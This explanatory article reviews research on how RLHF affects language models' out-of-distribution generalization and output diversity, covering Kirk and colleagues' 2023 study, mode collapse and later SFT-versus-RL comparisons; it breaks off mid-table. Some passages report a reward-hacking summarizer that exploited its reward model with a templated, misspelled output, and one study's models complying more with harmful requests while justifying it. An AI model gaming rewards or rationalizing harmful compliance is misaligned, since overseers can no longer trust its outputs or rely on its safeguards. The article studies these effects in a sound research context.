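# The RLHF tradeoff between out-of-distribution generalization and output diversity

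## The 2023 study and how it measured generalization and diversity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to what people want. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from the web, asks people to compare pairs of answers, and trains the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. ChatGPT and Claude both went through this kind of training. An older and simpler method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. Developers usually run SFT first, then RLHF.

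In October 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues from University College London, Meta and Oxford compared SFT and RLHF models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2024. They measured out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, meaning how well a model handles inputs of a different kind from those in its training data, and output diversity, meaning how much its answers differ from each other. RLHF models answered unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models did, but their answers were much less varied. Kirk and colleagues left open whether the tradeoff is fundamental or a defect of current methods, though they suspected some of both.

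Generalization matters because people type things into a chatbot that its trainers did not anticipate, and a model that works only on familiar inputs will fail them. Diversity matters for tasks such as writing stories or red teaming (producing hostile prompts that expose another model's faults), where a model is not much help if it keeps producing the same story or prompt.

### Early suspicions of mode collapse

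Researchers already suspected that RLHF narrows what a model produces, but the evidence was limited. Kirk and colleagues point to two earlier papers: *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, and *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues. Both reported a loss of diversity in particular settings and measured it with self-BLEU, a score of how many short word sequences each output shares with the others. Self-BLEU is a crude measure because two sentences with the same meaning but different wording count as diverse.

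In the 2022 Conjecture blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher janus described how little the replies of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied. When asked "are bugs real?", the model said almost identically every time that there is no one answer, and it often gave more than 99% probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Editing a reply partway through seldom changed how it ended. Raising the temperature, which controls how freely a model samples less probable tokens, didn't help either. Little changed at 1.4, and the text became incoherent at 1.9. Janus called the pattern "mode collapse", after a known fault of image-generating networks, and attributed it to RLHF.

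OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), and a reader's comment there describes the training method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* agrees, and identifies the later text-davinci-003 as the RLHF model.

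The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause. Another commenter relayed a remark by OpenAI's Jan Leike that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", but Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were trained with RLHF, the fine-tuned model may have learned to copy their habits. Janus also gave an example that certainly involved RLHF, an OpenAI summarization model that was over-optimized for high scores and wrote its summaries to one template, misspellings included. However, a follow-up forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models spread their probability more widely than base models. Outsiders could not settle the question by comparing OpenAI's products because they did not know what data had gone into each.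 Settling it required models with a common starting point, known data and different training methods.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues based their main comparison on LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only to imitate reference answers, by making each token of an answer more probable given the input and the tokens before it. It doesn't show the model which other answers it might have given are nearly as good and which are terrible.

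Comparisons carry some of that information. A person reads one input and two answers, and picks the better. The reward model, which begins as a copy of the same pretrained network, learns to predict these picks: it takes an input and an answer and returns a single number. During training, the two numbers r₁ and r₂ for a pair of answers become a probability that the person prefers the first,

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

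and the trainer adjusts the network to make the actual choices more probable. Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, amount to a prediction that 73% of the time the person will take the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 amount to exactly the same prediction, so only differences between scores carry meaning.

Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, and the model being trained is called the "policy". The policy writes its own answers to the training inputs, and the reward model scores them without using reference answers. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then shifts probability toward answers that scored better than expected. A "value function", an extra output layer on the same network, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, hence "proximal". In the summarization runs, each step generated 256 answers and made four training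 passes over them before generating new ones.

The quantity that PPO maximizes is not the raw score. For an input x and an answer y it is

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RLHF(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)), with β = 0.05.

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to input x. The first term is the reward model's score, which moves the policy toward answers that people would probably prefer. The second, the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which serves as the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π_RLHF / π_SFT) over the answers the RLHF policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favors answers that were improbable under SFT. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and its mistakes get worse on text unlike its training data. A policy that is free to maximize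 the score will learn to exploit those mistakes, as the summarizer with the misspelled template did.

The coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence penalty relative to the reward, and 0.05 is a low weight. Suppose the SFT model divides its probability evenly between two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a full point higher. Moving to a 90–10 split in favor of the higher-scoring answer raises the average score by 0.4. The divergence is about 0.37, so the penalty is less than 0.02. Kirk and colleagues took the value from *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues that supplied their summarization data, and their own early runs supported it. They also trained policies with β at 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0 to find out whether a stronger penalty would restore diversity.

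Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates N answers to an input, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Kirk and colleagues used 16 answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Each reply therefore requires 16 generations and 16 scorings, which is too much computation for most products, but the method is a useful control because it uses the same reward model as RLHF and skips the PPO training. If RLHF and best-of-N both differ from SFT in the same way, the reward model is the likely cause, whereas if only RLHF differs, the PPO training is the more likely cause.

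### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the judge

The first task was summarization. The models trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and the reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The in-distribution test used other Reddit posts. The OOD test used news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which require the same skill on very different text. Kirk and colleagues chose their training settings using only Reddit data, as a developer who cannot see future inputs would have to.

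For the second task, instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used ready-made models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for studying learning from human feedback. These models were also built on LLaMA 7B. For the in-distribution test, they generated a new set with AlpacaFarm's own procedure, so that the inputs would resemble the training data without repeating it. They also used two OOD test sets. AlpacaEval gathers instructions from various public datasets. Sequential Instructions, which they made for the study and considered the harder shift, contains requests with several dependent steps. One asks the model to sort a list of emotions into two categories and then explain why each belongs where it does.

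The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. SFT in the instruction task therefore means imitating an RLHF model, so SFT and RLHF are less clearly separated there than in summarization, where people wrote the demonstrations.

GPT-4 acted as the judge in both tasks. For each input, it chose the better of the model's answer and a reference answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 generated the reference answers to instructions. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly with each other.

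On existing human comparisons of summaries, GPT-4 made the same choice as the human 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as two human annotators agree with each other (roughly 70% and 66%). A second check was less reassuring. Two people each judged the SFT and RLHF models' summaries for 25 inputs from each test set. On the news articles, they preferred the model's summary to the reference 30% of the time for both models, while GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8%. This could easily be chance, since 8% of 25 inputs is two summaries, and agreement on individual items was a respectable 69% to 74%. Still, GPT-4's disagreement with the human judges was on the OOD test and favored RLHF.

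The generalization gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on OOD inputs. A small gap means that performance drops little on OOD inputs, not that the model is good. A model whose win rate falls from 30% to 20% has a smaller gap than one whose win rate falls from 50% to 35%, but it performs worse on both kinds of input. A claim that RLHF "generalizes better" may therefore refer to either the gap or the OOD win rate. The gap also reflects any difference in the quality of the references, since a professional news summary may be harder to beat than a Reddit user's.

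To check the summarization results, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of pretrained models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data to create unfamiliar inputs. In one version, the models trained on shorter posts and were tested on longer ones; in another, they trained on posts with more negative sentiment; in a third, they trained only on posts from r/relationships, the forum that supplies about 60% of the posts. These shifts are milder than the one from Reddit to news. Instead of GPT-4, the researchers used a separate reward model, trained on the undivided data, to judge the summaries. This avoids GPT-4's quirks but introduces another bias, because the evaluator was trained on the same pool of human comparisons as the reward models used in RLHF and best-of-N and may favor the same kinds of summaries.

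### Two kinds of diversity

Kirk and colleagues used three diversity metrics because no single number captures how varied a set of texts is. Each metric gives a higher score to a more varied set of outputs.

- **Distinct n-grams** measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the measure counts how many different ones the set contains, averaged over lengths from one to five. A correction for length (the "expectation-adjusted" version, or EAD) removes a bias toward short outputs.
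- **Sentence-BERT distance** measures variety of content. A separate network turns each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
- **Entailment and contradiction** measures logical variety. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes sentences from pairs of outputs and classifies whether one follows from the other or conflicts with it. More contradictions and fewer entailments give a higher score.

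The last measure is an awkward fit for summarization. If two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, so a high score may reflect errors more than useful variety.

The models supplied the material by writing 16 answers to each of 500 test inputs at temperature 1, which samples from a model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. Write y(i, j) for the j-th answer to input i, and D for any of the three measures. Per-input diversity is the average variety among answers to the same input:

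PerInput = (1/500) · Σᵢ D({y(i, 1), …, y(i, 16)}).

Across-input diversity takes only the first answer to each input and measures the variety of that collection:

AcrossInput = D({y(1, 1), y(2, 1), …, y(500, 1)}).

An example with two posts and two sampled summaries of each shows how per-input and across-input diversity can differ. In the first post, the writer's dog has eaten a sock, and in the second, a roommate has stopped paying rent. Model A summarizes the first as "My dog ate a sock" both times, and the second as "My roommate stopped paying rent" both times. Identical sentences have a similarity of 1, so the Sentence-BERT distance is 0 for each post and per-input diversity is 0. Across-input diversity compares one summary from each post. These have little in common, so their similarity might be 0.1, which gives a score of 0.9.

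Model B has the same first summaries as Model A, but its second samples are "Should I take my dog to the vet?" and "How do I get my housemate to move out?" If the similarity within each pair is about 0.5, per-input diversity rises to about 0.5. Across-input diversity stays at 0.9 because the first samples are the same, so both models get the same across-input score even though Model A's outputs for the same post vary less. Model C writes "I need advice about a problem at home" for every post and scores 0 on both measures. This is mode collapse in the strong sense, where the output stays the same even when the input changes.

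When diversity is measured by Sentence-BERT distance, a model can show the reverse of Model A's pattern, with high diversity per input and low diversity across inputs, only through sampling noise. If a model's summaries of a single post vary widely, its summaries of different posts will not be more alike on average. Much of the across-input score comes from the posts themselves, since any model that responds to their content will write varied summaries when 500 people describe 500 different problems.

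Kirk and colleagues report diversity only for summarization. Their first attempts to measure it in the instruction models showed no meaningful differences. They attribute this to the measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence. Answers to instructions are much longer, and RLHF lengthens them further.

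## Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning

The RLHF model had a higher win rate than the SFT model on every test set in Kirk and colleagues' 2023 study, familiar or unfamiliar. RLHF's advantage is much less clear in the generalization gap, the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. In summarization, every method did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The gaps between familiar instructions and AlpacaEval were also about equal. RLHF's gap was much smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain why RLHF models do so well with the public, whose requests often look nothing like the training data.

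RLHF and SFT tied on AlpacaEval, but in direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher there than on familiar instructions. Best-of-16 sampling's win rate against SFT rose by about as much. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods generalize better than SFT even on the easier shift. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on milder shifts.

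Best-of-16 also beat SFT everywhere. It did better than RLHF on summarization and worse on instruction following. Best-of-16 uses no reinforcement learning, so the reward model must account for at least part of the improvement over SFT. The reward model also worked well on news. It agreed with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, and human annotators also agree with each other less often on news. Best-of-16 still had the same generalization gap as SFT, probably because the SFT model wrote the 16 candidate summaries, and the reward model can't pick a good summary if all of them are bad.

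In summarization, the three methods ranked the same with the largest OPT model as with LLaMA, with best-of-N first, RLHF second and SFT third on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. As the OPT models grew, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar posts also shrank more clearly for RLHF than for SFT. However, two of the three shifts were too mild to reveal much about generalization, since SFT models performed almost as well when the sentiment or the forum changed.

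These results depend on automatic judges, and a small human check only partly supports them. On news articles, GPT-4 favored RLHF, but people rated the two models equally. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 gave both models 40%, while people favored RLHF by 48% to 40%. The human ratings therefore imply a generalization gap of 18 points for RLHF and 10 for SFT, whereas GPT-4's ratings of the same summaries imply gaps of 16 and 32. Each human figure comes from only 50 judgments, so an 8-point difference is just four judgments. The check is too small to show that SFT has the smaller gap, but it provides no human evidence that RLHF does better on news.

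### The case for reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues mention two possible reasons why RLHF might generalize better, but they test neither. One comes from *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which compares ways of learning from an expert. A learner that copies the expert's actions trains only on situations the expert reached, so its own mistakes put it in situations it wasn't trained for. Adversarial imitation learning instead lets the learner act for itself and trains it on the situations it reaches. SFT is a form of copying, while RLHF is closer to adversarial imitation learning because the policy trains on answers it wrote.

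Yoav Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) gives the other explanation. SFT trains a model to reproduce a demonstration even if the content conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining. If a demonstration gives the date of a battle that the model knows nothing about, the model may learn to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. In reinforcement learning the model generates the answers itself, so training doesn't force it to make claims that have no basis in its knowledge.

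The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) became the slogan for the view that reinforcement learning generalizes better. One of the paper's tasks, General Points, is a card game in which the model must combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the unfamiliar test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states this. SFT models did well under the training rule but often failed under the new one, while models that received reinforcement learning after some SFT were more robust. The reward came from an automatic check of the formula instead of a reward model, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

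Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in more ordinary math training. Their reinforcement learning models also improved on other subjects, whereas their SFT models often got worse at tasks that involve little reasoning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) linked this kind of forgetting to how far training moves a model from its base model. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so its output probabilities tend to stay close to the base model's. SFT data may include answers that the model would almost never write, and learning them requires a bigger change.

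### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) replied directly to this work in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blaming the training data for the failures of SFT. They trained Qwen and Llama models on General Points and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After ordinary SFT, the Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles. It solved none when the prompt renamed the four moves, for example using 1 for "up".

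To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new move names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions about move names, which had never varied in training. When each training example had its own randomly chosen names, success with unseen names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%.

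Varied prompts alone did not help with harder puzzles; the demonstrations also had to include written-out reasoning. With both changes, the Qwen model solved 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning, and scored 89% against 80% on the 11–12–13 version of General Points. SFT had originally looked weak on that version, and most of its improvement there came from the reasoning, since varied prompts alone raised the score only from 6% to 7%.

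That reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RLVR, then kept its correct answers as demonstrations. Their reinforcement learning baseline for Llama solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, so its poor results on unfamiliar ones may just mean that training went badly. It still led in General Points with five cards, at 37% against 23% for supervised fine-tuning.

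### How long supervised training lasts

The length of SFT also matters. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the advantage of reinforcement learning at the end of training, then tested earlier SFT checkpoints. On each of three tasks, at least one earlier checkpoint beat the final reinforcement learning model on unfamiliar problems. In General Points, a Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar problems, which gave the algorithm a useful mix of successes and failures.

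Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in general math training. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six unfamiliar benchmarks peaked at 55.3, fell to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and returned to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. The corresponding scores for a 3-billion-parameter version were 46.4, 42.0 and 43.6. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores what long SFT has damaged. Results varied by benchmark, however. In the larger model, reinforcement learning raised scores on two knowledge-heavy reasoning tests above their earlier peak, while instruction following stayed nine points below its peak. A developer would also struggle to tell when to stop SFT, because performance on familiar data keeps improving after the peak.

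*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports almost the opposite time course. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 math problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual result: math improved greatly, with little or no improvement elsewhere. Over eight passes, scores on several unfamiliar tasks dipped and then rose above the base model's. Coding scores went from 37.5% to 55.1%, and scores on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%.

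This recovery depended on good data and a capable model. When Ren and colleagues replaced the worked reasoning with short human-written solutions of uneven quality, the coding score fell to 20.4%. Even with the good data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. With the same model, problems and number of updates, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the reward setup.

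The two time courses conflict less than they seem to. Instruction following, truthfulness and safety account for about 85% of the decline that Jin and colleagues measured in the 7-billion-parameter model, and its reasoning scores hardly changed. In the later study, the clearest gains were also in reasoning, and safety got worse. After training on long reasoning, Ren and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests more often. They wrote justifications for complying, such as an educational purpose, in 67% of responses, compared with 6% for the base model.

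### Matching the amount of data

Most comparisons give reinforcement learning more answers to learn from, because it samples several answers to each question while an SFT dataset often has only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 math problems, with eight sampled answers per problem for reinforcement learning, and evaluated it on twelve benchmarks outside math. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

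The answers for SFT came from two sources: the model trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The first comparison used the same questions for SFT as for reinforcement learning, with one correct answer to each question that the source could solve. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning on math but worse on other tasks.

Hou and colleagues tried three ways of matching the SFT data more closely to the reinforcement learning data. The first used one correct answer for each of the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and it slightly improved generalization. The second used as many correct answers to each question as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,600 in total, and brought SFT close to the reinforcement learning score. The third added about 98,600 wrong answers to match the total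 number from reinforcement learning, roughly 138,000. With this third dataset, SFT on the reinforcement learning model's answers scored 43.7, almost the same as reinforcement learning. SFT on a mixture of 90% data from that model and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, which beat reinforcement learning.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | Total answers matched (about 138,000) |
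|---|---|---|
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Most of the wrong answers contain sound reasoning, which may explain why they help. Two AI graders judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample. Three passes over only the 39,600 correct answers took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but generalized less well. Ren and colleagues instead found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. Their examples were long answers from a much larger model, and such answers may take more repetition to learn.

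Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. An AI model labeled the methods in the sampled answers and found 138, from modular arithmetic to the pigeonhole principle, of which a few were common and many were rare. Sampling one answer per question from the reinforcement learning model covered 101 of them, and sampling eight covered 132. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often outside math. When Hou and colleagues left out solutions that used rare methods, the number of correct answers using those methods on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 108 to 40. They did not report how the overall score changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement rare methods explain.

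They also proved a version of the claim for a very simple network with one attention layer, trained for one step. Each question has K correct answers, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally and gives each a probability near 1/K, so the network can handle a new problem that calls for any one of them. SFT does just as well on answers that make up at least 1/log K of its data. If the test calls only for answers with a share below 1/K, SFT succeeds at most half the time. For K = 100, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%. The equal spread is a feature of the simplified setting, whereas the RLHF models' answers in the 2023 study became much less varied.

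The best mixture beat reinforcement learning by only 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was half and half, and it only tied with reinforcement learning, at 42.6 against 42.5. More importantly, nine tenths of the data in the winning mixture came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. SFT on the full amount of data from Qwen3-14B alone reached just 36.7. The experiment shows that supervised training can pass on the generalization that reinforcement learning produces, but a developer who used this recipe would still have to do the reinforcement learning first.

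Some of the measured generalization may also come from differences in answer format. In the experiment with one answer per question, the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where random guessing would score about 10. A score this far below chance suggests that the model's answers were unfinished or in a form that the scoring program could not read. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's score on the same test from 9.2 to 45.7, and part of that gain could come from learning to finish an answer properly.

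### Whether the later findings apply to RLHF

These challenges to the slogan come from RLVR on tasks with checkable answers, so applying them to RLHF is an inference. But the concern about unequal data seems to apply to RLHF too. In the summarization task, Kirk and colleagues gave both methods the same demonstrations, but only RLHF also used the human comparisons and up to 192,000 of its own sampled answers. Some of RLHF's higher win rate probably reflects this extra information. The strong results of best-of-16, which used the comparisons without reinforcement learning, also suggest this.

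The source of the demonstrations may also matter. In the instruction task, the SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003. This resembles Hou and colleagues' Qwen3-14B condition, the condition that generalized worst. RLHF's advantage on Sequential Instructions might be smaller if the SFT model were trained on answers closer to what it would write itself.

Other explanations fit less well. Fixed prompts don't easily explain the result on Sequential Instructions, because the instructions in the training data varied. Late forgetting is unlikely in summarization, because SFT made only one pass over the data. Too little training is possible, but the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues describe occurred with long reasoning, whereas a summary of a Reddit post is a sentence or two. Distance from the base model also explains RLHF's advantage poorly, because the KL penalty kept the policy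 close to the SFT model rather than the base model.

A fair test would be harder to run for RLHF than for math, where a program can pick out correct solutions for an SFT dataset. Choosing good summaries requires people or a reward model trained on their comparisons. Researchers could train an SFT model on answers sampled from the RLHF policy, selected by the same reward model and matched in number, and have people judge both models on unfamiliar inputs. If the SFT model did as well, the data would explain RLHF's advantage. If it still did worse on requests like those in Sequential Instructions, the reinforcement learning itself would more likely be the cause.

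## Why output diversity falls

In Kirk and colleagues' study, RLHF reduced output diversity more clearly than it improved generalization. With LLaMA, 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike under RLHF than under SFT, in both wording and content. The OPT models showed the same pattern at all five sizes. Under RLHF, the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote nearly the same summary 16 times. Its distinct n-gram score was 0.07, compared with 0.79 under SFT, and its Sentence-BERT distance was 0.06, compared with 0.45 under SFT.

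The measure of logical variety showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA, but fell from 0.06 to −1.54 for the largest OPT model. The tests on instruction following were inconclusive, so the evidence for a sharp fall comes only from summaries.

The RLHF and SFT models differed little in how diverse their summaries were across different posts. Kirk and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs, but the OPT results only weakly support this. The smallest OPT model's across-input Sentence-BERT diversity score was 0.63 under RLHF and 0.73 under SFT, and at 6.7 billion parameters both scores were 0.73. The LLaMA models still showed a small difference between RLHF and SFT. Best-of-16 sampling with LLaMA, which also uses the reward model, was about as diverse as SFT or more so in wording and content, so the reward model alone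 does not explain the difference.

Researchers disagree about why diversity falls. Some blame the objective that reinforcement learning maximizes, while others think the training data matters more. Still others argue that part of the loss is harmless, because when a model gives fewer bad answers, its answers also become less varied.

### What the objective rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a policy can lose diversity by doing exactly what its objective asks. For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

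J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Dividing its probabilities for two answers removes Z:

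π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the value in the 2023 study, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives that answer 55% of the time.

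The first split is much more extreme than the human preference the reward model predicts. For a reward gap of 0.1, it predicts that people would choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, which is almost a coin flip. A policy with β = 1 would reproduce those odds. Lowering β to 0.05 raises them to the twentieth power, so the policy favors the better answer by about 7.4 to 1.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential term is 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This often happens in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If a model initially gives one correct solution 30% of the time, another 3% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, training with a low β removes the wrong answers and leaves a split of about 91 to 9, which lowering β further does not change.

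*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. That paper considers collapse avoided if every answer keeps some probability, which the formula guarantees as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. But if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores one point lower, then at β = 0.05 the lower-scoring answer ends up about 485 million times less likely than the other and will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 16.

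Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. The usual "reverse" KL divergence averages over the policy's own answers, so it does little to stop the policy from dropping answers that the reference model gives. A "forward" divergence averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes these omissions more heavily. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) link the loss of diversity in RLVR to the use of reverse KL. But GX-Chen and colleagues find that a forward penalty also tends to favor a single region of good answers when the penalty weight β is low or when correct answers earn equal rewards.

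### Why a stronger penalty did not help

In Kirk and colleagues' sweep of β from 0.01 to 1.0, a stronger penalty generally made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made them less varied. If the formula described trained models well, the summaries would have become more varied, because a higher β moves the optimal policy back toward the SFT model, whose summaries varied a lot.

The optimum can't explain this result, so the explanation probably lies in how training approached it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that a policy takes during training. They analyze an idealized learner that chooses from a list of outcomes and adjusts their probabilities to raise its average reward. Let p be an outcome's current probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The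 log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so common answers get larger updates than equally good rare ones. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and bad answers make up the rest. If good answers get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, the average reward is 0.6 and both good answers have an advantage of 0.4. The update is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the gap between their probabilities grows.

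Sinha and colleagues also tested an example without language, a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. They trained a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others in the same group. The policy put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for randomness.

They conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, even with equal rewards. But if every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation predicts no change, so collapse requires either some worse outcomes or random noise from sampling. A KL penalty also changes the objective and pulls the policy back toward π*. The analysis could therefore explain why a policy is narrower than the optimum when training stops, but not why a stronger penalty would make it narrower still.

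Some details of the 2023 training runs might explain the fall in diversity. Kirk and colleagues normalized advantages, a common practice that rescales them to a standard size in each batch. With a high KL penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy is close to the starting one, so real differences in advantage soon become small. Normalization would then amplify the remaining noise, and the policy could keep drifting toward the answers it happened to sample.

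Another possibility comes from splitting the penalty into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* does:

−KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_SFT(y).

The first part of the penalty, the entropy H, rewards spreading probability over many answers. The second part rewards answers that the SFT model finds likely, and a model could maximize it alone by always giving the SFT model's most likely answer. Exact training balances the two. If noisy training optimized the second part more effectively than the first, a stronger penalty would reduce diversity.

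The policy was also limited in what it could learn. Kirk and colleagues froze 80% of the network's layers to save computation, and a single network had to serve every prompt, so it could not set the probabilities for each post independently. They stopped training early because the run had converged by about 250 steps, but a steady average reward doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of individual answers have settled. They did not test any of these explanations. The objective remains a plausible cause of the low diversity at β = 0.05, but the sweep shows that the formula poorly predicts the effect of changing β.

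### What the training data contributes

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of several training stages, and an earlier stage may already have reduced the model's output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions and the training data. They studied 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, math, coding and story writing. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt.

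The models belong to three lineages with a common base model:

- **Think** learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model, and finally RLVR.
- **Instruct** went through the same three stages but learned to answer directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources.
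- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

The table shows how much of the base model's Sentence-BERT diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
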